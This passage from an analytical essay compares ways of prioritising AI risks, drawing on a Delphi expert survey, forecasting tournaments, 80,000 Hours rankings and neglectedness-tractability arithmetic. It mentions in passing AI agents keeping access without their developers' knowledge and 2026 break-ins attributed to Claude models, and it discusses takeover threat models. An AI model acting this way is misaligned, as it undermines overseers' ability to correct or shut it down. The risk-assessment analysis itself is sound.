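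An earlier date doesn't by itself make a failure more likely, but faster progress should raise the probability of misalignment because developers would have less time to learn from small accidents before they have to control much stronger systems. In the survival example, that probability would have to double, from 10 to 20 per cent, before alignment tied with the economic risk. METR's estimate is a good reason to prepare for misalignment sooner, but it isn't enough on its own to show that the probability is that high.

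For each framework, the table below lists the earliest sign to look for, the failure that would make it binding, and the assumption that most affects its rank.

| Framework | Earliest sign | Binding failure | Assumption that carries the most weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment-based | AI agents keep running or keep their access without their developer's knowledge | People can no longer correct the systems or switch them off | Misaligned systems would seek lasting power, and developers would not learn to stop them in time |
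| Political-regulatory | One office gains sole command of autonomous weapons or of the best models | A ruler no longer needs anyone who could refuse an order | Governments hand force and administration to AI before deciding whom it must obey |
| Long-tail | Cheap AI-assisted attacks start to succeed against well-defended real targets | The damage spreads so far that society can't rebuild | The worst events are permanent and not just terrible |
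| Economic-systemic | Labour's share of income keeps falling through booms and recessions | People can no longer use votes or money to reverse the change | Political rights stop protecting people once the state doesn't need their work |

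## Putting probability and severity on one scale

The probabilities in the survival example were invented, and replacing them with published ones is difficult. Two estimates are comparable only if they cover the same period, assume the same response from governments and companies, and count losses from the same threshold. The risks also have to be separate, so that none contains another.

Christiano's 10 per cent for a single year, for example, is about 45 times Carlsmith's annual risk if Carlsmith's 10 per cent for the period to 2070 is spread evenly over 48 years. The assumed response matters because a forecaster who expects strict laws after the first serious accident will give a lower figure than one who assumes that nobody reacts. The threshold matters because any event that kills a million people also kills 50, so at least 50 deaths must be at least as likely as a million. The risks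 need to be separate because an insurer that listed "house fires" and "kitchen fires" would always find house fires at least as likely, since they include kitchen fires, and would learn nothing from the ranking.

### How 272 experts rated 24 risks

The most thorough attempt at a common scale is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland published in June 2026. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, though mostly from North America and Europe. The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

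Each expert rated only risks in fields they said they knew. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), according to how likely they thought each level was between 2025 and 2030. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue as before, with no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

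Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in financial losses. These are the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
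| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

Of the 24 risks, 18 had at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe under business as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, only five stayed above 10 per cent, but none fell below 5 per cent.

The experts also considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility for acting to governments, regulators, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI. They judged information, finance and national security to be the most exposed sectors.

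### Where the 24 risks belong

Comparing the four frameworks on this scale means sorting the study's risks among them. Another reader could reasonably move several of these.

| Framework | Risks in the Delphi study |
|---|---|
| Alignment-based | Misalignment; lack of transparency |
| Political-regulatory | Power centralisation; competitive dynamics; governance failure; disinformation and surveillance |
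| Long-tail | Dangerous capabilities; weapons and cyberattacks; security flaws in AI systems; unreliable systems; interactions between many AI agents |
| Economic-systemic | Inequality and unemployment; devaluation of human effort; loss of human agency; overreliance |
| None of the four | False information; loss of a shared reality; fraud and scams; environmental harm; discrimination; unequal performance; toxic content; loss of privacy; AI welfare |

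Ranking only the four frameworks can miss serious risks, as the last row shows. False information was among the five most severe risks. Environmental harm started at 17 per cent and was still at 12 per cent after mitigation, according to PPC Land (2026), a trade news site.

"Dangerous capabilities" is the hardest to place. It covers abilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design, whether the harm comes from a malicious person, a misaligned system or an accident, so it overlaps with both misalignment and weapons. If it is assigned to the alignment-based framework, that framework ranks first instead of the long-tail one, even though the experts' answers are the same. Power centralisation has a similar problem, because its definition includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, which is also an economic concern.

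### Three rankings from the same answers

The study's two scenarios let readers rank the risks by initial probability, by probability after mitigation, or by the percentage-point reduction from mitigation.

| Risk | Business as usual | After mitigation | Points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 10 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 9 |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 7 |
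| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% | 8 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 10 |
| Inequality and unemployment | Between 11% and 19% | 11% | At most 8 |

The 17 per cent for misalignment is the 9 per cent that remained after mitigation plus the 8 points that mitigation removed. The range for inequality and unemployment is inferred from the fact that mitigation lowered the expected severity of every risk, but inequality did not have one of the four largest falls in catastrophic probability, the smallest of which was 8 points.

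Competitive dynamics changes rank the most. It is near the bottom by initial probability and last after mitigation, but ties for first by points removed. Inequality and unemployment rises to tie with power centralisation after mitigation, and both then rank above misalignment. The political-regulatory framework therefore contains both a risk that the experts thought mitigation would reduce as much as any other and one that they expected to persist. One expert said power centralisation persists because the organisations developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits.

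Each ranking suits a different decision. A government that is doing nothing should look at the initial probabilities. One that already plans ordinary precautions should look at the probabilities that would remain after them, because those risks need further measures. The points removed are a rough guide to where a first effort would help most, but the study didn't examine which measures would work or how much they would cost.

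A risk that starts high also has more room to fall. As a share of the starting figure, competitive dynamics falls by almost 60 per cent, dangerous capabilities and misalignment by a little under half, and power centralisation by about 40 per cent. Competitive dynamics still falls the most, so its starting point doesn't fully explain the drop. The size of the drop may also depend on what the experts imagined, because the study described pragmatic mitigation in one sentence. An expert who pictured an international agreement to slow the race would expect a much larger fall than one who pictured voluntary testing.

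### Why small gaps between the risks mean little

The confidence intervals are too wide to settle most of the order. Dangerous capabilities lead competitive dynamics by 4.9 points, but the 95 per cent range for that gap is about −2 to 12 if the two sets of answers are treated as independent. The data do separate dangerous capabilities from false information, with a gap of 8.7 points and a range of about 2 to 15. These ranges measure only disagreement among the experts, so they wouldn't reveal a mistake that most of the panel shared.

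The severity scores, 3.49 and 3.44, are even closer. The average expert could produce that gap by moving five of their 100 points up one level. The score also hides extreme outcomes. In MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, it is a probability-weighted average of the level numbers, so the step from 4 to 5 counts the same as the step from 1 to 2. A risk that is certain to cause "substantial" harm (level 3) therefore scores the same as one with an even chance of being negligible (level 1) or catastrophic (level 5). In financial terms, the first costs at most $100 million, while the second has an expected loss of at least $50 billion. For heavy-tailed losses, the chance of catastrophe is a better guide than the mean score.

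But that chance depends on a threshold that covers very different losses. The scale had ten types of harm, and MIT FutureTech told the experts to rate each risk by the highest level it reached on any of them. A risk could therefore count as catastrophic because of a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy. Treating the first two as equal implies that a life is worth $100,000, whereas American regulators use more than $10 million. The researchers suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong at the same level as more than 100 million deaths. Two risks with the same 18 per cent chance of catastrophe could differ enormously in the expected severity of that catastrophe.

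The study compares its results with safety guidelines for dams and similar hazards, under which a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe in five years would be intolerable. The comparison is fair if the experts had mass deaths in mind, but less convincing if many of them were thinking of financial losses spread across the world economy.

A different group of experts rated each risk. About 125 people claimed expertise in misalignment, 80 in power centralisation, 66 in inequality and unemployment, and 34 in environmental harm. People often specialise in a danger because it worries them, so some of the differences in ratings between risks may be due to who rated them.

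One question avoided this problem by having every expert choose their top three concerns from the full list. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 per cent of experts), power centralisation (23.5 per cent) and disinformation (22.1 per cent). Random choices would have given each risk 12.5 per cent, so there was some agreement, but almost three-quarters of the experts left weapons and cyberattacks out of their top three. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on this question and twentieth by severity.

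MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) also warns against combining the figures, because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact. If 18 independent risks each had a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85 per cent, but if all 18 were names for the same event, it would be 10 per cent. The study did not collect estimates of the joint probability, so it can't show where the actual figure falls between such extremes.

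It is also unclear how much of the danger AI adds. Commenting on *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (Slattery, 2026), a forum post about the study, Vasco Grilo asked whether the probabilities would change much if the questions covered all causes, not just AI. If they wouldn't, experts may be attributing existing dangers to AI because people now use it in almost everything. For example, a financial crisis in 2029 would probably involve AI trading systems even if they didn't cause it.

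### What forecasting tournaments found

Forecasting tournaments use stricter thresholds and produce much lower estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. Its 169 participants included subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. They exchanged arguments about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, and were rewarded for accuracy and persuasiveness. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent.

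For a catastrophe by 2030, the Delphi researchers cite tournament estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent, at least 60 times lower than their own figure for dangerous capabilities. But the tournaments required about 800 million deaths, while the Delphi figure required one million. If the distribution of deaths has a heavy tail, the higher threshold alone could explain much of the difference. Under a Pareto distribution with exponent a, raising the threshold 800-fold divides the probability by 800^a, which is about 55 when a = 0.6 and 800 when a = 1.

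The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions resolved by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and experts performed about equally well overall, so the tournament's record doesn't settle which group to believe. Both groups underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. This is a reason to distrust very low risk estimates that depend on slow AI progress, though forecasters who were wrong about mathematics may still be right about the chance of mass deaths.

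More results will come in 2030, but they will not help much with the largest risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* notes that most existential risk forecasts for 2030 were very low, so nearly every forecaster will look right if nothing happens. The institute will also check questions on epidemics and nuclear weapons, partly to see whether people who predict well over five to eight years hold different views about existential risk.

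### The 2026 forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's newest results on these risks are in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which reports a survey it ran between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The institute asked experts whether AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period died by the end of it. Experts answered separately for slow progress, in which AI is a capable assistant in 2030, and for rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

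| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The result differs between scenarios by a factor of about five for the later dates and more than twelve for 2030. A reader who takes METR's findings about Anthropic as a sign of rapid progress has reason to give more weight to the second row.

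The survey also provides an answer to Grilo's question, because it covered catastrophes from any cause. If progress is rapid, the median expert puts the risk of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 15 per cent and attributes about two-thirds of that risk to AI. If progress is slow, AI's share is about 30 per cent.

The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance, and the median superforecaster 70 per cent, of a much smaller disaster by 2050, an AI-driven event that would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Both groups gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it occurred, would come by 2031. Multiplying these medians gives a chance by 2031 of roughly 16 per cent for experts and 18 per cent for superforecasters.

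This is hard to reconcile with the Delphi study, which put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone at 21.5 per cent by 2030, even though its death threshold was 20,000 times higher. One explanation is that the Delphi study reports means and the institute reports medians. If nine people say 1 per cent and a tenth person says 50 per cent, the median is 1 per cent but the mean is almost 6 per cent. The Delphi study also counted harm to rights and democracy, which the institute's question did not.

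The Delphi study's experts may also have added up small losses over five years, while the institute asked about a single event. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. Even with slow AI progress, the institute's median expert expected $25 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031. Losses from 2026 to 2030 would total about $170 billion, well above the Delphi study's financial threshold, without any single event that people would call a catastrophe. AI would be responsible for only part of that sum, but counting accumulated losses can still make a large difference to the estimates.

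For the political-regulatory framework, experts in the survey estimated how many of the ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. Two of them, China and Russia, are authoritarian now. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert saw roughly a 25 per cent chance that four or more would be. This estimate can't be ranked against the 1 per cent chance of mass deaths by 2030, because the dates and losses are different, and a country can become authoritarian for reasons unrelated to AI.

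The wording of such surveys needs as much care as the numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct an earlier report on the same panel after readers noticed that it presented predictions about other panellists' future answers as ordinary probabilities.

### Are these probabilities too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, think governments should not base policy on such numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a trustworthy probability needs either a record of similar events or a well-tested theory. Car insurers have such a record because thousands of young drivers crash every year, and astronomers tracking an asteroid have such a theory. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither, so their numbers are personal judgements that look like measurements. Narayanan and Kapoor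 call this "pseudo-quantification". Skill at ordinary forecasting doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can check whether it carries over to events that almost never happen.

More data on small accidents would not necessarily help. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, points out that a trend fitted to deaths from AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction. But that trend would describe today's systems, not the future ones people are worried about.

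Defenders of forecasting reply that decisions imply probabilities whether or not anyone states them. A government that compares only expected costs and rejects the $500 million pandemic programme from the long-tail example is acting as if the yearly chance of a pandemic were below 1 in 2,000. Stating the number at least lets other people challenge it. Anyone who thinks the estimates are too poor to justify restrictions also can't use them to show that restrictions are unnecessary.

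This reply is right, but it proves less than its defenders sometimes suggest. Rejecting the programme doesn't mean anyone has good evidence for a figure that low, and the government needs to know only whether the chance is above or below the break-even point. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, which fits this use of probabilities quite well.

Decisions also depend on who will bear the loss, so they are a poor guide to what people believe. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compared the Delphi ratings with public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Of the 100 largest, 32 per cent acknowledged no AI risk. Almost no company in the full sample mentioned power centralisation, competitive dynamics or dangerous capabilities. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85 per cent acknowledged discrimination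 as a risk and 15 per cent acknowledged misalignment.

This does not show that these developers think misalignment is improbable. A customer can sue over discrimination, while much of the harm from a misaligned system or an AI race would fall on outsiders. A company may also manage a risk without discussing it in public. The sample also leaves out several leading developers because they were not listed on a stock exchange.

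### Separating evidence from ignorance

A single probability can't show whether it rests on strong evidence or a guess. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, illustrates this with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank, which suggests a one in three chance of rolling a star. But the three unseen faces could all be blank or all have stars, so the actual chance could be as low as one in six or as high as four in six.

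Lohn calls the lower figure "belief", the strength of the evidence that something will happen, and the higher one "plausibility", what remains after subtracting the evidence that it won't. If C is the evidence for a catastrophe, N the evidence against it and I the ignorance, the three add up to 1:

belief = C

plausibility = C + I = 1 − N

If the unknown part is assumed to resemble the known part, as with the die, the ordinary probability is C / (C + N).

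The same probability can therefore describe very different states of knowledge. A 25 per cent chance of extinction could mean 0.25 for, 0.75 against and no ignorance. It could also mean 0.001 for, 0.003 against and 0.996 ignorance, in which case there is almost no evidence either way.

This could also change the Delphi ranking. The study did not collect such figures, so the ones below are invented to roughly reproduce its probabilities for two of the risks.

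| Risk | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 21% | 12% | 55% |
| Power centralisation | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.89 | 18% | 2% | 91% |

The probabilities are only three points apart. A government that acts on demonstrated dangers would rank weapons and cyberattacks far above power centralisation, while one that wants protection from any danger it can't rule out would rank power centralisation first. The assumption that there is more evidence about weapons and cyberattacks is reasonable, at least for cyberattacks, which Lohn notes are common enough to study with ordinary statistics.

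Belief and plausibility are still judgements when they come from experts, so the method doesn't supply missing evidence. But it requires only two extra questions, which ask how strong the evidence is that a harm will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. If the Delphi researchers repeated their study with these questions, the answers would show whether each of their close rankings reflects knowledge or a shared lack of it.

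## Weighing permanence, warning time, neglect and tractability

Even exact figures for probability and severity are not enough to decide which risk to work on first. Suppose a flood threatens 1,000 houses in a town and a fire threatens 200. The flood is the larger danger, but 500 engineers are already raising the river banks, while the fire brigade has two members. A newcomer would add almost nothing to the engineers' work but would enlarge the brigade by half. The best choice could change again if owners could rebuild after a fire but not after a flood, if residents would have a week's warning of the flood, or if the brigade had no water.

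The same four considerations apply to AI risks: whether the loss is permanent, how much warning people get, how few people already work on the problem (neglectedness), and how much extra effort would reduce the risk (tractability).

### Permanence and future generations

*How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, an article from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, compares a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everyone. The philosopher Derek Parfit made a similar comparison in 1984. With 8 billion people alive, the wars would kill 7.92 billion and 8 billion, so someone who counts only the present population would call extinction about 1 per cent worse. Someone who also counts future generations would call it far worse, because it prevents every life that would have followed. If humanity would otherwise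 have lasted another 100 million years, with one generation per century, that would be a million generations.

The weight a person gives to the future can therefore reverse a ranking. In an invented example, a pandemic has a 10 per cent chance of killing 800 million people, after which society recovers. An AI takeover has a 0.5 per cent chance of killing everyone. If humanity survives, a trillion more people will live. In the table, each of these future people counts as some fraction of a person alive today.

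| Weight of a future person | Expected loss from the pandemic | Expected loss from the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 million | 40 million |
| 0.8% | 80 million | 80 million |
| 10% | 80 million | 540 million |
| 100% | 80 million | 5.04 billion |

The takeover ranks above the pandemic for anyone who gives a future person more than 0.8 per cent of the weight of a present one. This assumes society always recovers from the pandemic. If society never recovered from one such pandemic in 20, both disasters would have a 0.5 per cent chance of destroying the future, and the pandemic would rank first whatever weight future people were given. People who disagree about how much future generations matter should therefore also check whether they agree about the chance of recovery.

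A loss can also be permanent without killing anyone. For someone who counts mainly present people, a thousand-year dictatorship matters mainly for as long as people alive today live under it. That person would give more weight to pandemics, cyberattacks and lost wages in the next few decades, and less to a slow loss of influence that becomes complete in 2120. A takeover would still rank high if it were likely to happen soon.

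80,000 Hours says its list rests on four assumptions: that AI as capable as people may arrive soon and change the world, that extreme catastrophes deserve priority, that future generations matter, and that uncertain projects can be worth trying. Without these assumptions, it says, AI would stand out less, and factory farming and global health would rank higher. If concern for animals were also dropped, global health might come first. But someone who cared only about people alive today and expected transformative AI as soon as 2030 would plausibly still rank AI and biological risks at the top.

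That last claim depends on how much people can achieve. 80,000 Hours suggests that 10,000 people might lower the risks from AI by 1 per cent and so save 80 million lives, or 8,000 each. It estimates that this is perhaps 20 times what one person could save by donating to global health over a career. These figures assume a fall of one percentage point, for example from 5 to 4 per cent. If the 10,000 people instead removed one-hundredth of a 5 per cent risk, they would save 4 million lives, or 400 each, which is about the same as the donor.

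### Can gradual disempowerment wait?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson gives a practical reason to leave gradual disempowerment until later. He argues that an AI takeover or a coup may become apparent only when it is too late to respond, and that powerful systems or people would be pushing to make it happen. Disempowerment through competition would take longer, so people could study it as it happened and use advanced AI to respond much better than they could today. They would also all have a strong reason to stop it if everyone were losing control.

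Davidson also doubts that the kind of AI this process needs would last. It has to be flawed enough to serve people badly but not so flawed that it seeks power. If millions of such systems spent years working on alignment, he thinks they might either correct the flaw or turn out to be misaligned enough to make takeover the main danger. He accepts that AI could stay between these two outcomes, for instance if companies knew how to build truthful AI but chose not to.

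Warning times do differ, but by less than this suggests. The break-ins by Claude models in 2026 gave developers some notice of misalignment, and an elected leader who removes checks on his power one by one gives the public years of notice. Even with warning, people may be unable to stop a danger.

David Collingridge argued in a 1980 book on the control of technology that a society can easily change a technology's course early on, but doesn't yet know enough about its effects. Once the effects are clear, change has become slow and expensive. For example, a city in 1910 could have planned its suburbs around trams, but few people foresaw the traffic that cars would bring. By 1970 everyone could see the traffic, but hundreds of thousands of people lived in houses they could reach only by car. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* applies the Collingridge dilemma to AI and observes that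 most governments have so far chosen mild measures or none.

Gradual disempowerment fits the dilemma well. In 80,000 Hours' account of the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, the first users of AI prosper and signs of harm appear only later. By then, a company's share price may collapse if its board overrules its AI, and officials may not understand the systems behind a public service well enough to change them.

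People may also become less able to respond. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that fast progress, competition or deliberate deception could leave people unable to understand what is happening or act in their own interests. Davidson hopes that truthful AI advisers would prevent this. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that political leaders already listen to bad advisers when better ones are available. Another suggested that leaders might knowingly accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a century and their AI does whatever it wants afterwards.

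Waiting is safe only under this condition:

time until the evidence convinces people + time needed to respond < time until they can no longer respond

Suppose the evidence becomes convincing after 12 years, a new tax system takes five years to build, and voters lose the power to demand one after 15. If officials wait for the evidence before they start, they will finish two years too late. If they design and test the system beforehand, so that introducing it takes only two years, they will finish with a year to spare. Davidson may be right to postpone most of the work, since people will know more later, but his argument doesn't justify waiting to measure human influence or prepare a response.

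Preparation can also create warning time for faster disasters. 80,000 Hours recommends regularly sequencing the genetic material in wastewater and flagging anything that grows exponentially. If infections double every three days, detecting an outbreak at 1,000 cases instead of a million gives about 30 more days of warning.

### What one more person can add

Neglectedness and tractability determine how much difference an extra person makes. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* combines them with scale in a method that the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, first created. It calls tractability "solvability":

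scale = good done / share of the problem solved

solvability = share of the problem solved / percentage increase in resources

neglectedness = percentage increase in resources / extra person

Multiplying the three factors cancels the middle terms and leaves the good done per extra person. Someone who joins 1,000 others increases the workforce by 0.1 per cent, while someone who joins 50 increases it by 2 per cent.

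80,000 Hours thinks returns usually diminish logarithmically, which means each doubling of effort solves about the same share of a problem. Going from 50 people to 100 then achieves as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Each newcomer to the small field achieves 20 times as much on average, because the same progress takes 50 extra people instead of 1,000.

*Against neglectedness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight. One reason for doubt is that a field may need a minimum size. If auditing an AI company takes a team of 30, the first 29 may achieve little. 80,000 Hours accepts that returns might increase at very small scales, but thinks this is unusual.

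Neglect is also a good sign only if other people have bad reasons for ignoring a problem. They may undervalue future generations, which would leave good opportunities open. But they may instead have looked at the problem and found nothing useful to do.

How broadly someone defines a problem also affects how pressing it looks. Malaria ranks above global health as a whole because it is one of the most promising parts of that field. An advocate could make almost any AI risk look neglected by defining it narrowly enough, so the estimate of scale has to cover the same narrow problem as the count of people working on it.

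### 80,000 Hours' order and its head count

80,000 Hours had listed "risks from artificial intelligence" as its top problem since 2016, and its article on the subject was mainly about misaligned systems. *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* explains that the organization split the subject into several problems in June 2025. It added AI-enabled power grabs near the top and said that working on them might be even more important than working on AI takeover, because so few people work on power grabs. It also warned that further study could make power grabs look less pressing.

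In its 2026 ranking, the top three problems are nearly tied:

1. Loss of control of advanced AI
2. AI-enabled concentration of power
3. Engineered pandemics

Great power conflict, factory farming, wild animal suffering, global health and climate change come after these. 80,000 Hours lists gradual disempowerment separately, as one of several "emerging priorities", and thinks the right person could have an even greater impact there than on the top three. It does not list job losses as a main problem of their own.

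The alignment-based framework ranks roughly first, the political-regulatory one second, the long-tail one third and the economic-systemic one last, but the first three are nearly tied, so their order means little. The order of risks within power concentration is also uncertain. *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration* lists the relative importance of power grabs, gradual disempowerment and the intelligence curse among the things that people need to understand better.

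80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, where control means safeguards that limit the damage if a system is misaligned. For many other AI risks, it puts the number in the tens. It counts a few dozen people working on AI-enabled power concentration, and fewer who do so full time.

The figure of 1,000 is rough. It relies on McAleese (2025). *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* uses team pages, LinkedIn and published work to estimate that there are about 600 full-time-equivalent staff in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work. The non-technical group includes policy and advocacy, so the total covers more than alignment and control. A commenter noticed that McAleese's revisions had consistently gone upwards and suggested that he might still be undercounting by 50 to 100 per cent.

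The count for power concentration has the opposite problem, because many judges, officials, academics and campaigners already resist concentrated power without thinking about AI. 80,000 Hours usually counts only people who work directly on a problem, and lowers its solvability rating if other people do much of the useful work.

### A worked example for three risks

Suppose misalignment and coups are equally probable and equally bad, so that they have equal scale. Davidson guesses that gradual disempowerment is about ten times less likely, so it has a tenth of that scale. If all three are equally tractable, the value of adding one person to a problem is its scale divided by the number of people already working on it. All the figures except Davidson's discount are illustrative.

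| Risk | Scale | People | Value of one more person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| AI-enabled coups | 10 | 50 | 0.2 |
| Gradual disempowerment | 1 | 50 | 0.02 |

Coups rank first by a wide margin. Gradual disempowerment is the least likely of the three, but an extra person working on it still achieves twice as much as one working on alignment. If only the 600 technical staff in McAleese's count work on alignment, alignment's value rises to about 0.017, still slightly below that of gradual disempowerment.

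Davidson's discount concerns likelihood, so a scale of 1 assumes that losing influence gradually would be as bad as a coup or a takeover. Someone who thinks it would be half as bad would use 0.5, which produces a tie with alignment. The discount also applies only to cases where people have solved alignment. Davidson finds versions with partly misaligned AI more plausible, and anyone who counts those as gradual disempowerment would use a larger scale.

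The weakest assumption is that all the risks are equally tractable. The next table keeps the tractability of alignment at 1 but lowers gradual disempowerment to 0.4 and coups to 0.025.

| Risk | Scale | People | Tractability | Value of one more person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 10 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Gradual disempowerment | 1 | 50 | 0.4 | 0.008 |
| AI-enabled coups | 10 | 50 | 0.025 | 0.005 |

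The order is now completely reversed. Gradual disempowerment falls behind alignment if it is less than half as tractable. That is easy to believe, since Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete plan to stop it. Coups fall behind only if they are less than one-twentieth as tractable as alignment. That is a large gap, but 80,000 Hours' solvability scale covers a much wider range, from problems that doubling the effort would solve completely to problems where it would solve only 0.01 per cent.

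80,000 Hours says so few people have tried to prevent AI-enabled power concentration that it can't yet tell what works. It is hopeful because almost everyone would benefit from preventing it, including most powerful people, who might otherwise lose to a rival. Better security inside AI companies also looks practical. But the economic forces may be too strong, and a badly executed plan could make matters worse, in which case tractability would be negative and adding people would do more harm. For now, 80,000 Hours advises most people to keep the risk in mind instead of working on it directly, even though it ranks the problem second.

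These gaps also look less decisive by 80,000 Hours' own standard. It scores problems on a scale where two points mean a tenfold difference, and treats a gap of three points or less as a close call. The twentyfold lead of coups over alignment in the first table equals 2.6 points, and the twofold lead of gradual disempowerment only 0.6, so both are close calls. 80,000 Hours also thinks the true differences between problems are smaller than the differences in its scores, partly because work on one problem can help with another.

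### One person's choice and a whole field's

A marginal value is the value of adding one more person, and it changes as people move between areas. In the first table, gradual disempowerment loses its lead over alignment once 50 more people join it, because its marginal value falls to 1 divided by 100, or 0.01. Work on coups could take on another 950 people before losing its lead.

If a funder could reassign all 1,100 people and the three problems were equally tractable, the best division would be in proportion to scale, because nobody could then achieve more by moving. That would put about 524 people on alignment, 524 on coups and 52 on gradual disempowerment. Although the next person would achieve more on gradual disempowerment than on alignment, gradual disempowerment already has about the right number of people, so the imbalance is mainly between alignment and coups.

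A priority list written for individuals can therefore mislead a government. A career adviser can recommend the most neglected risks on the assumption that most of the world will ignore the advice. A government that moved its whole safety budget to the most neglected risk would leave the risks it had been funding neglected.

### Four questions for any ranking

Before accepting a ranking, a reader should ask whose resources it is meant to guide, which values and time horizon it assumes, and what change would overturn it. The table applies these questions to 80,000 Hours' list and to one from a hypothetical health ministry, which ranks AI-assisted pandemics first and omits AI takeover.

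| Question | 80,000 Hours' list | The health ministry's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Whose resources? | One more person choosing a career | A fixed budget and staff trained in public health |
| Which values? | People now and in the future, and animals | The country's present residents |
| Which horizon? | The long-run future, with powerful AI possibly arriving within a decade | Ten years |
| What would overturn it? | Good evidence that AI will change little, or a rush of people into the top problems | Good evidence that a takeover is likely within ten years and that the ministry could help prevent it |

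Both rankings could be reasonable, because they guide different decisions. The last question is the most useful when the answer includes a number. Someone who ranks coups above alignment based on the figures in the first table should change their mind if 1,000 more people start working on coups, or if coups prove less than one-twentieth as tractable. If they would keep the same order either way, they are basing their ranking on something other than those figures.

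## Checking for overlap, chain reactions and conflicting remedies

Any such ranking also assumes that the risks are separate and that work on one leaves the others unchanged. If two entries describe the same event, the ranking counts it twice. If one harm makes another more likely, a low-ranked risk may matter mainly because of the harms it leads to. A remedy for one risk can also make another worse.

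### One disaster under several headings

In a hypothetical example, a criminal gang uses an AI model to shut down a region's hospitals. The developer had skipped some safety tests to release the model before a rival's, and the hospitals had not fixed a known flaw. The gang acted from malice, the developer responded to bad incentives, and the hospitals were incompetent. An analyst with separate entries for misuse, competition and system failure could count the resulting deaths three times.

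In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) objects to dividing disasters into accidents and misuse. He argues that "accident" makes a disaster sound unpredictable, which excuses developers who should have known better, while "misuse" suggests that somebody wanted it. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but Krueger thinks most people are selfish enough to accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit. He expects most existential risk from AI to come from incentives that make such recklessness normal.

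Several readers defended the distinction. Rohin Shah, later the lead author of Google DeepMind's safety plan, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" can sound as if nobody was at fault. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, wanted one term for disasters that the people who switched on the AI intended and another for disasters they didn't intend. He said newcomers tend to assume that any talk of AI catastrophe is about villains. Krueger called Shah's comment a good point and said he objected mainly to treating the two terms as if they covered every case.

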